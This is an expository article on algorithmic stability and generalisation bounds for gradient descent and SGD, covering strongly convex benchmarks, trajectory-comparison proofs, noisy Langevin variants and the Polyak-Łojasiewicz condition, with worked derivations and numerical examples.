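# Stability and generalisation of gradient descent under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz and strict-saddle conditions

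## Generalisation, stability and what convexity provides

A model generalises if it does about as well on new data as on its training data. Algorithmic stability is one of the main tools for proving this. The idea is to compare two models trained on datasets that differ in a single example. If the two models always have nearly the same losses, then no one example has much influence, and the average training loss must be close to the expected loss on fresh data.

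Stability analysis dates back to 1978, when Rogers and Wagner used it to study nearest-neighbour classifiers, as Feldman and Vondrak (2018) recount in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, introduced the strong form of stability that most later work starts from. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, applied it to stochastic gradient descent, which, with its variants, is used to train almost all neural networks. The cleanest results in this line of work need a convex, roughly bowl-shaped training objective. Neural networks do not have one, so much later work has looked for weaker conditions under which stability still holds.

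### Risks and how they split

Write z for an example (a photograph with its label, say), w for the vector of numbers that makes up a model's parameters, and f(w; z) for the loss, a number that grows as the model w does worse on z. A training set S = (z₁, …, zₙ) consists of n independent draws from one unknown distribution. Each model then has two averages attached to it:

F_S(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(w; zᵢ), the empirical risk;

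F(w) = E f(w; z), the population risk.

The empirical risk F_S can be computed from the sample S. The population risk F, the expected loss on a new example, is the quantity of interest, but computing it requires knowing the data distribution. A learning algorithm A maps S to parameters A(S), and the generalisation gap is F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S)).

If w is fixed before the data are seen, F_S(w) is an average of n independent terms with mean F(w), and it typically differs from that mean by an amount of order 1/√n. But A(S) depends on the same examples that measure its empirical risk. *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) identifies this dependence as the key difficulty. For example, a program that memorises every training label has zero empirical risk but may be useless on new examples. The classical remedy, uniform convergence, bounds the gap between F_S(w) and F(w) for every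 possible w at once, which is often wasteful and can fail outright for very large model classes. Stability arguments concern only the model that the algorithm returns.

A small gap is not the whole goal, since a model can be equally bad on old and new data. The goal is a small excess risk, F(A(S)) − F(w⋆), where w⋆ minimises the population risk. With ŵ for a minimiser of the empirical risk, the excess risk splits as

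F(A(S)) − F(w⋆) = [F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S))] + [F_S(A(S)) − F_S(ŵ)] + [F_S(ŵ) − F(w⋆)].

The brackets are, in order, the generalisation gap, the optimisation error (how far the algorithm stopped short of the lowest empirical risk) and a leftover. Hardt and colleagues show that the leftover can only help, on average. By definition F_S(ŵ) ≤ F_S(w⋆) for every sample, and the expectation of F_S(w⋆) is exactly F(w⋆), because w⋆ does not depend on the sample. So

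E[excess risk] ≤ E[generalisation gap] + E[optimisation error].

Optimisation theory bounds the optimisation error, and stability arguments bound the generalisation gap. There can be a trade-off between the two, because more training steps usually lower the optimisation error but also give a single example more chances to influence the result.

### Gradient descent and four properties of a loss

Gradient descent (GD) starts at some w₀ and repeats the step

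wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇F_S(wₜ),

where the step size η is a small positive number. Each step moves downhill on the empirical risk and costs n gradient computations, one for each example. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) replaces the full gradient by the gradient on one example zᵢ, with the index i chosen at random at each step:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η ∇f(wₜ; zᵢ).

The stochastic gradient, averaged over i, points in the same direction as the full gradient, and each one takes 1/n as much computation. In some analyses, the algorithm also projects w back onto a bounded set after every step.

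The results we can prove about either method depend on the shape of the loss. The table lists the standard assumptions, where u and v are any two parameter vectors and the example z is fixed.

| Property | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G-Lipschitz | f(u) − f(v) ≤ G‖u − v‖; for a differentiable loss, ‖∇f(v)‖ ≤ G | hinge loss max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩), with y = ±1 and ‖x‖ ≤ G |
| L-smooth | ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖ | squared loss ½(⟨w, x⟩ − y)², with ‖x‖² ≤ L |
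| convex | f(u) ≥ f(v) + ⟨∇f(v), u − v⟩ | the hinge loss and the squared loss |
| μ-strongly convex | f(u) ≥ f(v) + ⟨∇f(v), u − v⟩ + (μ/2)‖u − v‖² | any convex loss plus (μ/2)‖w‖² |

The Lipschitz constant G bounds the size of the slope, and the smoothness constant L bounds how fast the slope changes. The graph of a convex function lies on or above each of its tangent planes. If the function is strongly convex, the gap is at least an amount quadratic in the distance from the point of tangency.

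A loss can have some of these properties without the others. Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, point out that the gradient of the squared loss, (⟨w, x⟩ − y)x, is unbounded in w, so no finite G exists unless w stays in a bounded set. The hinge loss has a finite G but is not smooth, because it has a corner. The squared loss on a single example is not strongly convex, because it is flat in every direction perpendicular to x, although the average over many examples can be. No function is both Lipschitz and strongly convex on the whole space, because a strongly convex function gets arbitrarily steep, so theorems that assume both have to confine w to a bounded set.

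### Measuring stability

Let S and S′ be two training sets of size n that differ in one example. An algorithm has uniform stability ε if, for every such pair and every test example z,

E[f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z)] ≤ ε,

where the expectation covers only the algorithm's own random choices, such as the indices in SGD. This is a worst case three times over: in the dataset, in the replacement and in the test example.

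Uniform stability is so strict that it rules out some reasonable methods. Bousquet and Elisseeff give the example of a deterministic classifier whose loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Its uniform stability can only be 0 or 1, and it is 0 only when the algorithm ignores its data. A rule that labels a point by a vote among its k nearest training examples therefore has a uniform stability of 1, even though dropping one of the n training examples changes the label of a random point with probability at most k/n. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, also says that uniform stability can be too strong a condition for large non-convex models.

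Pointwise hypothesis stability, also from Bousquet and Elisseeff, replaces the worst case over datasets by an average. An algorithm has it with constant β if, for each i,

E|f(A(S); zᵢ) − f(A(S without zᵢ); zᵢ)| ≤ β.

Here one compares the loss on zᵢ with and without zᵢ in the training set. For losses between 0 and M, the mean square of the generalisation gap is then at most M²/(2n) + 6Mβ. A β of order 1/n therefore guarantees a typical gap of order 1/√n, which is weaker than one might expect from such a small β.

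On-average stability is weaker still. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the training set S with zᵢ replaced by a fresh, independent example zᵢ′. In the form that Lei and Ying (2021), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Learning with Gradient-Dominated Objective Functions*, use, an algorithm has on-average stability ε if

(1/n) Σᵢ E[f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); zᵢ) − f(A(S); zᵢ)] ≤ ε.

There is no absolute value, so increases and decreases may cancel. The result is the average amount by which the loss on an example rises when that example is removed from the training set.

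### Why stability bounds the gap

The quantity on the left-hand side of the on-average stability definition equals the expected generalisation gap, even though that definition looks like the weakest of these. Lecture notes from the University of Washington (2025) prove the equality in a few lines by swapping a training example with a fresh one.

By definition, the expected empirical risk of the trained model is the average over i of E f(A(S); zᵢ). For the population risk, one needs an example that played no part in training, and zᵢ′ is one; so E F(A(S)) = E f(A(S); zᵢ′) for every i. Now zᵢ and zᵢ′ are independent draws from the same distribution, which means that exchanging their names leaves any expectation unchanged. The exchange turns S into S⁽ⁱ⁾ and zᵢ′ into zᵢ, so

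E f(A(S); zᵢ′) = E f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); zᵢ).

Averaging over i and subtracting the expected empirical risk gives

E[F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S))] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); zᵢ) − f(A(S); zᵢ)].

If the algorithm has uniform stability ε, every term on the right lies between −ε and ε, and hence so does the expected gap.

The argument does not use convexity, smoothness, the number of parameters or the richness of the model class. All the difficulty lies in showing that a given algorithm is stable. The result also holds only on average over training sets. The gap may be positive on some training sets and negative on others, so a small average does not by itself guarantee a small gap on most of them.

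### The benchmark: strongly convex objectives

Stability is easy to prove in the classical case of exact minimisation of a strongly convex empirical risk. Suppose F_S and F_S′ are μ-strongly convex and differ only in the ith example, which is zᵢ in S and zᵢ′ in S′, and that the loss is G-Lipschitz. Let ŵ and ŵ′ be the minimisers of F_S and F_S′, and let D be the distance between them.

A strongly convex function rises above its minimum by at least μ/2 times the squared distance from the minimiser. Applying this to each function at the other's minimiser gives

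F_S(ŵ′) − F_S(ŵ) ≥ (μ/2)D² and F_S′(ŵ) − F_S′(ŵ′) ≥ (μ/2)D².

Add the two inequalities. The n − 1 examples that the datasets share cancel, and what is left is

μD² ≤ (1/n)[f(ŵ′; zᵢ) − f(ŵ; zᵢ) + f(ŵ; zᵢ′) − f(ŵ′; zᵢ′)] ≤ 2GD/n,

where the last step uses the Lipschitz property twice. Dividing by μD gives D ≤ 2G/(μn). One more use of the Lipschitz property shows that the loss on any example whatever changes by at most 2G²/(μn), which is therefore the uniform stability of the minimiser. With G = 1, μ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, that comes to 0.002.

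Bousquet and Elisseeff proved a bound of this order in 2002 for learning with a quadratic penalty. In the present notation, their bound is G²/(μn) for deleting an example and at most twice that for replacing one. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) uses the growth of only one of the two functions and obtains 4G²/(μn). The constants hardly matter here. A penalty such as (μ/2)‖w‖² is the same in F_S and F_S′, so it cancels along with the shared examples, and G need only bound the slope of the part of the loss that depends on data. No single function therefore has to be both Lipschitz and strongly convex.

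An exact minimiser has no optimisation error, so its expected excess risk is also at most 2G²/(μn). This bound falls like 1/n, faster than the 1/√n fluctuations of an ordinary average, and the dimension of w does not appear in it.

Convexity alone does not guarantee that a minimiser of the empirical risk generalises. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues construct a problem in which w lies in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions and each example is a string of d fair coin flips. The loss is the length of w after setting to zero every coordinate whose flip is 0. This loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz, and the best model is w = 0, which has zero loss. But if d = 2ⁿ, then with probability above 0.63 some coordinate has a flip of 0 in all n examples. The unit vector along that coordinate minimises the empirical risk, with a value of zero, but its population risk is ½. More data does not help if d keeps growing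 as 2ⁿ. In infinitely many dimensions, adding a small term to the loss makes a bad minimiser the only one.

Adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to a convex empirical risk makes it λ-strongly convex. The minimiser of the penalised risk then has stability 2G²/(λn), and if ‖w⋆‖ ≤ B the penalty adds at most λB²/2 to the excess risk. Choosing λ = 2G/(B√n) makes the two terms equal, for a total of 2GB/√n. The benchmark for any non-convex theory is therefore an excess risk of order 1/n for strongly convex objectives and 1/√n for merely convex ones, with no dependence on dimension in either case.

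### Without convexity

The convex theory does not apply to neural networks, whose empirical risk has many stationary points, so it cannot explain why they often fit the training data almost perfectly and still do well on new examples. The proof above fails at its first step, because a non-convex function can be nearly as low far from its minimiser as at it. Suppose n − 1 examples have loss (w² − 1)², which has minima at −1 and 1, and one more has loss (w² − 1)² + w. The average is (w² − 1)² + w/n, whose lowest point is close to −1. If the odd example is replaced by one with loss (w² − 1)² − w, the lowest point jumps close to 1, however large n is. Some condition has to exclude or control such jumps, and two have received the most attention in stability theory. Charles and Papailiopoulos (2017), in *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima*, use the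 Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality, under which the gradient can be small only where the empirical risk is close to its minimum. Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz use the strict-saddle property, under which every stationary point is either a minimum inside a strongly convex basin or a point where the risk curves strictly downward in some direction.

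## Following two training runs step by step, and why this fails without convexity

The proof in the previous section compared two exact minimisers, but training seldom reaches one. SGD stops after some number of steps, and its output depends on the path it took. Hardt and colleagues therefore compare two SGD runs, one on S and one on S′, with the same starting point and the same random indices, and bound how far apart they can drift.

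### What one step does to the distance

Let wₜ and wₜ′ be the parameters of the two runs after t steps, and let δₜ = ‖wₜ − wₜ′‖. Both runs start from the same parameters, so δ₀ = 0. Because the loss is G-Lipschitz, their final losses on any example differ by at most Gδ_T, where T is the number of steps. A bound on the average of δ_T therefore gives uniform stability.

At each step, SGD draws a shared example with probability 1 − 1/n, and both runs apply the same map, w ↦ w − η∇f(w; z), to two different points. With probability 1/n, it draws the example that differs. The two gradients may then point in opposite directions, but each has length at most G, so the distance between the runs is at most 2ηG greater than if both had used the same example. The rest of the bound depends on the map's expansion factor, which is the largest possible ratio of the distance between two points after the map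 to the distance before it.

For the one-dimensional loss (a/2)w², a gradient step of size η multiplies the distance between any two points by |1 − ηa|. With small steps, the points move closer together if the curvature a is positive, stay the same distance apart if it is zero, and move further apart if it is negative.

The general case follows the same pattern. For any L-smooth loss, the triangle inequality gives

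‖u − η∇f(u) − v + η∇f(v)‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖ + η‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ (1 + ηL)‖u − v‖,

so the factor is at most 1 + ηL.

Suppose the loss is also convex, and write g for ∇f(u) − ∇f(v). The new squared distance is ‖u − v‖² − 2η⟨g, u − v⟩ + η²‖g‖². Convex L-smooth functions satisfy ⟨g, u − v⟩ ≥ ‖g‖²/L, so the new squared distance is at most ‖u − v‖² − η(2/L − η)‖g‖². The factor is therefore at most 1 when η ≤ 2/L.

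If the loss f is μ-strongly convex, then h(w) = f(w) − (μ/2)‖w‖² is convex and (L − μ)-smooth. A gradient step on f with step size η equals 1 − ημ times a gradient step on h with step size η/(1 − ημ). For η ≤ 1/L, that step on h does not increase the distance between two points, so the step on f multiplies the distance by at most 1 − ημ.

### Convex and strongly convex losses

For convex losses and steps ηₜ ≤ 2/L, averaging over the random draw gives E δₜ₊₁ ≤ E δₜ + 2ηₜG/n. Adding up the steps and using the Lipschitz property once more, Hardt and colleagues obtain the uniform stability

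(2G²/n) Σₜ ηₜ.

With G = 1, a constant step of 0.01 and ten passes over the data (T = 10n), this is 0.2 whatever n is. Longer training needs smaller steps. Suppose the starting point lies within a distance D of a minimiser of the empirical risk. A classical bound on the optimisation error of the average of the iterates is D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2, and the stability of that average is about ηTG²/n. With the best η, the sum of the two is

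(DG/√n) √((n + 2T)/T).

This bound is √3·DG/√n after one pass and falls towards √2·DG/√n as T grows, so SGD reaches the 1/√n benchmark for convex losses after any number of passes. Earlier analyses of SGD's population risk covered only a single pass.

For strongly convex losses with a constant step η ≤ 1/L, the recursion is E δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ημ) E δₜ + 2ηG/n. Each step shrinks the distance by a constant factor and adds a fixed amount, and these effects balance when the distance is 2G/(μn). The uniform stability is therefore at most 2G²/(μn) for every T, which is also the bound for the exact minimiser. The theorem requires every single-example loss to be strongly convex, which adding a quadratic penalty to a convex loss ensures. It also requires projection onto a bounded convex set so that G is finite. This projection never increases distances, so the recursion still holds.

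Full gradient descent satisfies the same recursions without any averaging, because the gradients of F_S and F_S′ at the same point differ by at most 2G/n. The average loss F_S has to be convex or strongly convex, but the single-example losses only need to be smooth and Lipschitz.

### Negative curvature and the late arrival of the odd example

Without convexity, the bound on the growth factor per step is 1 + ηL, which compounds over many steps. With ηL = 0.01, it allows a distance to grow by a factor of about 21,000 in 1,000 steps. Hardt and colleagues still get a useful bound by combining two observations.

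First, step sizes ηₜ ≤ c/t slow the growth. Between steps t and T, the product of the factors 1 + cL/k is about (T/t)^(Lc), which grows as a power of T rather than exponentially. Second, SGD usually takes a long time to meet the example that differs, so the steps are usually small by the time the runs separate. The chance that it meets this example within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n, and until then the two runs are identical. Hardt and colleagues call this the burn-in period.

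Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1. If SGD meets the odd example within the first t₀ steps, the losses differ by at most 1. If not, the recursion starts from zero at step t₀. Together, these two cases bound the uniform stability by about

t₀/n + (2G²/(Ln)) (T/t₀)^(Lc).

Raising t₀ increases the first term and lowers the second. The best choice is t₀ = (2cG²)^(1/(1+Lc)) T^(Lc/(1+Lc)), and the result, up to factors that depend on L, c and G, is

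T^(Lc/(1+Lc)) / n.

For c = 1/L the bound is √T/n, which equals 1/√n after one pass (T = n). The bound stays below 1 until T reaches about n^(1+1/(Lc)), which is many passes when c is small. Weight decay with penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² lowers the expansion factor to 1 + η(L − λ), so L becomes L − λ in the exponent.

In the two-valley example from the previous section, all but one of the examples have loss (w² − 1)², and the odd one has an extra +w in S and −w in S′. Suppose both runs of full gradient descent start at w = 0, the top of the hill between the valleys. The shared losses have zero slope there, so the first steps have length η/n, in opposite directions. But the curvature at the top is −4, so each step near it multiplies the distance between the runs by about 1 + 4η. With η = 0.01 and n = 100,000, the runs are in different valleys after roughly 300 steps, and their losses on the odd example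 differ by about 2. Hardt and colleagues also note that full gradient descent, which has no burn-in period, is not uniformly stable for non-convex losses.

If SGD uses steps c/t instead, it stays exactly at 0 until it draws the odd example, typically after about n steps, and the two runs then move only about 2c/n apart. With c = 0.25, the distance is still of order 1/n ten passes later. SGD is stable here because it has barely left the top of the hill between the valleys, so its loss is still near the highest value there.

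Hardt and colleagues also measured the distance in real networks. They built two training sets that differed in one randomly substituted example, trained a network on each with the same random seed, and recorded how far apart the parameters were after every 100 updates. They tested image classifiers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a recurrent language model. The distance grew more slowly than linearly with the number of steps, even with constant step sizes, for which the theory gives only an exponential bound. Halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation gap. When they placed the differing example at the start of training, the runs separated much faster, most clearly on ImageNet. The burn-in effect is therefore real, but applying the factor 1 + ηL at every step greatly overestimates how fast the runs separate in these networks.

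### Small steps against convergence

The constant c cannot be as small as stability would like, because the algorithm also has to lower the empirical risk. Suppose F_S satisfies the PL inequality, ½‖∇F_S(w)‖² ≥ μ(F_S(w) − min F_S), and let eₜ be the expected optimisation error after t steps. Smoothness and the PL inequality together give

eₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 2μηₜ) eₜ + ½LG²ηₜ².

With ηₜ = c/t, the factors 1 − 2μc/t multiply to about T^(−2μc), which is the fraction of the initial error that remains. On a quadratic valley of curvature μ, the remaining fraction is actually of this order. For c = 1/L and κ = L/μ = 100, it is T^(−0.02), so about four fifths of the initial error remains after 100,000 steps. For the whole error to fall at the rate 1/T, c must exceed 1/(2μ). The usual choice is c = 1/μ, for which Karimi and colleagues proved in 2016 that the optimisation error is at most LG²/(2μ²T).

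With c = 1/μ, the product Lc in the stability bound equals the condition number κ, so the bound is T^(κ/(1+κ))/n. If n = T = 100,000 and we ignore constants, the bound is about 0.35 for κ = 10 and about 0.89 for κ = 100, on a loss that never exceeds 1. Getting the bound down to 0.1 after one pass would take 10¹¹ examples for κ = 10 and 10¹⁰¹ for κ = 100. The exponent is always at least ½ because L ≥ μ, which follows from combining the PL inequality, ½‖∇F_S‖² ≥ μ(F_S − min F_S), with the smoothness bound, ½‖∇F_S‖² ≤ L(F_S − min F_S).

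Yuan, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Training Accelerates Convergence of Testing Error Over SGD*, combine bounds on optimisation and generalisation error to bound the excess risk when F_S satisfies the PL inequality. If every single-example loss is also convex, their bound is of order L log(nL/μ)/(μn) after about nL/μ steps. If the single-example losses are not convex, the bound is of order √L/(μ√n), and they stop after about √(nL)/μ steps.

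The non-convex bound works because of that early stop. With L = 1, μ = 0.1 and n = 100,000, the formula gives about 3,200 steps, so SGD never uses at least 96% of the training set. When T is that small, there is hardly any need to follow the two runs. The probability that SGD has sampled the example that differs between the two training sets is at most T/n, so for losses between 0 and 1 the uniform stability is at most T/n, with no assumption about curvature. Adding this to the optimisation error LG²/(2μ²T) and choosing the best T gives G√(2L)/(μ√n), which has the same order in n, L and μ as the non-convex bound. In general, T^(κ/(1+κ))/n improves on T/n only by a factor T^(1/(1+κ)), which is 1.12 for κ = 100 and T = 100,000.

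In 2018, Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid the conflict by assuming steps of c/(t log t) with c between 2/μ and 1/L. Yuan and colleagues point out that this range is empty unless L < μ/2, which cannot happen without constraints on w.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to keep the step size constant for a while and then cut it, as practitioners do. To reach an optimisation error of ε, this schedule needs on the order of 1/(με) iterations, compared with L/(μ²ε) for step sizes of order 1/(μt). But they prove this only for convex losses and two kinds of nearly convex objective. One kind becomes convex after adding (ρ/2)‖w‖² with ρ no larger than μ/4. The other has gradients that always point sufficiently away from one particular global minimum.

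### How much a sharper analysis can gain

For convex and strongly convex losses, a better proof could improve Hardt and colleagues' bounds by at most a constant factor. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Stability of SGD* by constructing losses whose instability matches the bounds up to constants. Their construction uses quadratic losses in which the odd example pushes w along a direction v in S and along −v in S′. In the convex case, the losses have no curvature along v, so every draw of the odd example moves the runs apart by a step and no other example brings them back. The average distance between the runs is exactly Σηₜ/n.

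The same construction with curvature −L along v makes every step stretch the distance between the two runs by the full factor 1 + ηL. With a constant step size, the instability grows exponentially in T. A useful bound for long runs with constant steps therefore needs a condition on the loss or the data beyond smoothness.

For step sizes a/(Lt), Zhang and colleagues also state an improved upper bound of order T^a/n^(1+a), with an extra factor of log n when SGD samples with replacement. One step of their proof is doubtful, because it fixes the time t at which SGD first draws the differing example but then counts that draw as adding only 2ηₜG/n on average to the distance between the runs, although the runs may already be 2ηₜG apart. The argument also requires a < 1. Step sizes suited to the PL inequality have a = κ, which is at least 1, so the improvement would not apply to them even if the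 proof were sound.

Using the data can improve the bound further. In *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), Kuzborskij and Lampert bound on-average stability and replace L in the exponent with a smaller number that depends on the average curvature at the starting point, the noise in the gradients and how far the initial risk is above its minimum. Starting in a low, flat region, such as one found by pretraining, therefore gives a better bound. But their theorem assumes c ≤ 2/L, with a stricter limit for long runs. A step constant of 1/μ satisfies c ≤ 2/L only if κ ≤ 2, so the conflict with convergence remains.

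Zhang and colleagues prove another data-dependent result for linear models, where the loss depends on w only through ⟨w, x⟩. As with the squared loss, the loss on a single example is not strongly convex, but the average can curve upward in every direction that the examples span. If the curvature in those directions is at least ξγ, where ξ describes the spread of the inputs and γ is the least second derivative of the loss in ⟨w, x⟩, then the on-average stability is at most 16G²/(ξγn) for any number of steps. The result requires a small step size and a quadratic penalty, but the penalty's weight can be as small as order 1/n⁴. Lei and Ying also assume convexity only of the average objective F_S, so the single-example losses need not be convex.

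Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, poses a similar difficulty. Hardt and colleagues left its effect open but suspected that it might speed up training at the cost of generalisation. *A Survey of Optimization Methods for Training DL Models* (Wang and Choromanska, 2025) lists a bound for strongly convex losses that holds only if the momentum weight is small. For η = 1/L the limit is 1/(3(κ + 1)), or 0.03 when κ = 10, whereas 0.9 is common in practice. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) gives a positive answer in its title. For plain SGD, the survey still lists the convex and non-convex bounds of Hardt and colleagues, a decade after they appeared.

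### Adding noise

A different way to stop the growth is to change the algorithm. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds Gaussian noise to each step:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηgₜ + √(2ην) ξₜ,

where gₜ is the average gradient over a random mini-batch of k examples, ξₜ is a standard Gaussian vector, and the temperature ν sets the amount of noise. The analysis also needs a condition that keeps the parameters from wandering off. A loss is dissipative if there are constants m > 0 and b ≥ 0 such that, for all w,

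⟨∇f(w), w⟩ ≥ m‖w‖² − b.

A loss f is dissipative if ⟨w, ∇f(w)⟩ ≥ m‖w‖² − b for some constants m > 0 and b ≥ 0. Far from the origin, the negative gradient of such a loss always has a component pointing back towards the origin, but closer in the loss may have any number of hills and valleys. Weight decay with the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² makes every G-Lipschitz loss dissipative, because the inner product of w with the gradient of the penalised loss is at least λ‖w‖² − G‖w‖, which is at least (λ/2)‖w‖² − G²/(2λ).

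Stability now concerns the distributions of the final parameters, so a proof may pair up the noise in the two runs however is convenient. If both runs receive the same noise, it cancels in the difference between them, and they can stay in separate valleys. The runs eventually meet if one instead receives the other's noise mirrored along the line between them. A suitable measure of the distance between the two distributions therefore shrinks at every step whose mini-batch doesn't contain the example that differs between the datasets. The rest of the argument resembles the strongly convex case, where the distance shrinks at most steps and can grow by only a bounded amount at the others.

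Farghly and Rebeschini (2021), in *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings*, used this argument to prove the first bounds for SGLD on non-convex losses that stop growing with time and vanish as n grows. For Lipschitz, smooth losses with weight decay, their bound on the expected gap after T steps is a constant times

min{ηT, (C + 1)n/(n − k)} · (k/n + √(ηd)),

where d is the number of parameters and C measures how slowly the two distributions approach each other. A step size of order 1/(n²d) gives a rate of k/n that does not depend on T or d.

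The bound can have very large constants and requires a very small step size. When λ < L, C contains the factor exp(2G²(L − λ)/(νλ²)). For G = L = ν = 1 and λ = 0.1 this is e¹⁸⁰, or about 10⁷⁸, and lowering the temperature so that SGLD settles closer to a minimum makes it even larger. The constants become moderate when λ ≥ L, but then the penalty has made the objective convex. With 100,000 examples and a million parameters, a step size of order 1/(n²d) is about 10⁻¹⁶, which is far too small for training. The time-independent bound also requires mini-batches smaller than the full dataset, because otherwise every step uses the example that differs between the two datasets.

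Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning*, add noise only in the proof. They compare ordinary SGD with a hypothetical copy whose parameters carry a little Gaussian noise, and bound the generalisation gap using information theory instead of the distance between two runs. For bounded losses they get a rate of n^(−2/3). The bound includes a term for how much the loss changes under the noise, so it is small only where the loss is fairly flat around the solution.

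Zhu, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2023), in *Uniform-in-Time Wasserstein Stability Bounds for (Noisy) Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the time-independent bounds to non-Gaussian noise with finite variance. For non-convex losses without added noise, their bound still does not grow with T, but as n increases it tends to a positive number that depends on how far the loss is from convex. This agrees with the two-valley example, in which a constant step size can leave the runs in different valleys however many examples they share.

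## What the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition says about a loss

Following two runs step by step gives only weak bounds for non-convex losses trained to convergence. A stability proof can instead compare the places where the runs end, provided that both reach the bottom of their empirical risks. The PL inequality guarantees this without convexity. As in the previous section, it requires that, for some constant μ > 0 and every w,

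½‖∇F_S(w)‖² ≥ μ(F_S(w) − min F_S).

If a loss satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition with constant μ, its gradient norm is at least √(2μh) wherever the loss is h above its minimum. The quadratic loss (μ/2)‖w‖² attains this bound at every point.

Polyak published the inequality in 1963 as a condition under which gradient descent converges quickly. In the same year, Łojasiewicz showed that every real-analytic function satisfies a similar inequality near each of its critical points, possibly with a different exponent. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt named the condition in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (2016). In their retrospective, *The Polyak-Łojasiewicz Paper* (2026), they recall that they first called it "strong invexity" before finding that the term already had another meaning.

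### Convergence of gradient descent

If F_S is L-smooth, a gradient step with η = 1/L lowers it by at least ‖∇F_S(wₜ)‖²/(2L). The PL inequality turns this into a fraction of the remaining error:

F_S(wₜ₊₁) − min F_S ≤ F_S(wₜ) − min F_S − ‖∇F_S(wₜ)‖²/(2L) ≤ (1 − μ/L)(F_S(wₜ) − min F_S).

Each step multiplies the error by at most 1 − 1/κ, a rate called linear convergence. With κ = 100, about 460 steps are enough to reduce the error a hundredfold. The proof is shorter than the usual one for strongly convex functions.

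Conversely, suppose that a gradient step with η = 1/L removes at least a fraction ρ of the error from any starting point. Smoothness limits the decrease in one step to 3‖∇F_S‖²/(2L), so F_S satisfies the PL inequality with μ = ρL/3. Abbaszadehpeivasti, de Klerk and Zamani (2023) prove in *Conditions for linear convergence of the gradient method for non-convex optimization* that for smooth functions the inequality is necessary and sufficient for linear convergence to the optimal value.

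Acceleration improves the worst-case rate of gradient descent on strongly convex functions but not on PL functions. On a strongly convex function, Nesterov's accelerated method needs only about √κ·log(1/ε) gradients to reach an error of ε. Yue, Fang and Lin (2023), in *On the Lower Bound of Minimizing Polyak-Łojasiewicz functions*, show that on PL functions any method that uses only gradients and function values needs on the order of κ·log(1/ε) in the worst case, which plain gradient descent already achieves.

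### From slope to distance

Stability proofs need distances between parameter vectors, but the PL inequality involves only the gradient norm and the gap between the loss and its minimum. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) relates these quantities to distance using gradient flow, in which w moves continuously with velocity −∇F_S(w).

Let h = √(F_S(w) − min F_S). By the chain rule, h falls at the rate ‖∇F_S‖²/(2h). The PL inequality gives ‖∇F_S‖ ≥ √(2μ)·h, so h falls at least as fast as √(μ/2)·‖∇F_S‖. But ‖∇F_S‖ is also the speed of the motion, so the whole path has length at most √(2/μ) times the initial value of h. The path ends at a minimiser, and the nearest minimiser cannot be further away than the length of the path. Writing dist(w) for the distance from w to the nearest minimiser and squaring, we get quadratic growth:

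F_S(w) − min F_S ≥ (μ/2) dist(w)².

Substituting this into the PL inequality gives the error bound:

‖∇F_S(w)‖ ≥ μ dist(w).

Quadratic growth and the error bound both hold with the same μ as the PL inequality. Quadratic growth replaces strong convexity in comparing the minimisers of F_S and F_S′. The error bound implies that a point with a small gradient is close to a minimiser.

For smooth functions the error bound also implies the PL inequality, with the smaller constant μ²/L, because smoothness gives F_S(w) − min F_S ≤ (L/2) dist(w)². Quadratic growth does not imply it. The inequality forces every stationary point to be a global minimum, since its left-hand side is zero there, and optimisers call functions with this property invex. Karimi and colleagues give a function with quadratic growth that lacks it:

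f(x) = x²/2 − 4x + (3/2) log(x² + 1) + 4 arctan x, with slope x(x − 2)²/(x² + 1).

The minimum of f is 0, at x = 0, but its slope is also zero at x = 2, where f is about 0.84. Gradient descent started to the right of 2 with a step size of at most 1 never gets past x = 2.

### A non-convex example

The function f(x) = x² + 3sin²x, also from Karimi and colleagues, is a parabola with ripples. It is not convex, because f(π/2) is about 5.5, which is more than the average of f(0) and f(π), about 4.9. The last column of the table gives the largest μ for which the PL inequality holds at each x.

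| x | f(x) | slope | curvature | slope²/(2f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 3.52 | 5.24 | 6.61 |
| 1.0 | 3.12 | 4.73 | −0.50 | 3.58 |
| 1.5 | 5.23 | 3.42 | −3.94 | 1.12 |
| 2.0 | 6.48 | 1.73 | −1.92 | 0.23 |
| 2.2 | 6.80 | 1.55 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 3.0 | 9.06 | 5.16 | 7.76 | 1.47 |

Karimi and colleagues use μ = 1/32, and an exercise solution from the University of Mannheim uses 1/6. The best possible value is about 0.175, which the ratio reaches near x = 2.2. The curvature is at most 8, so κ is about 46 with the best constant and 256 with 1/32. Even in one dimension, a valid but loose constant can make the guaranteed convergence more than five times slower.

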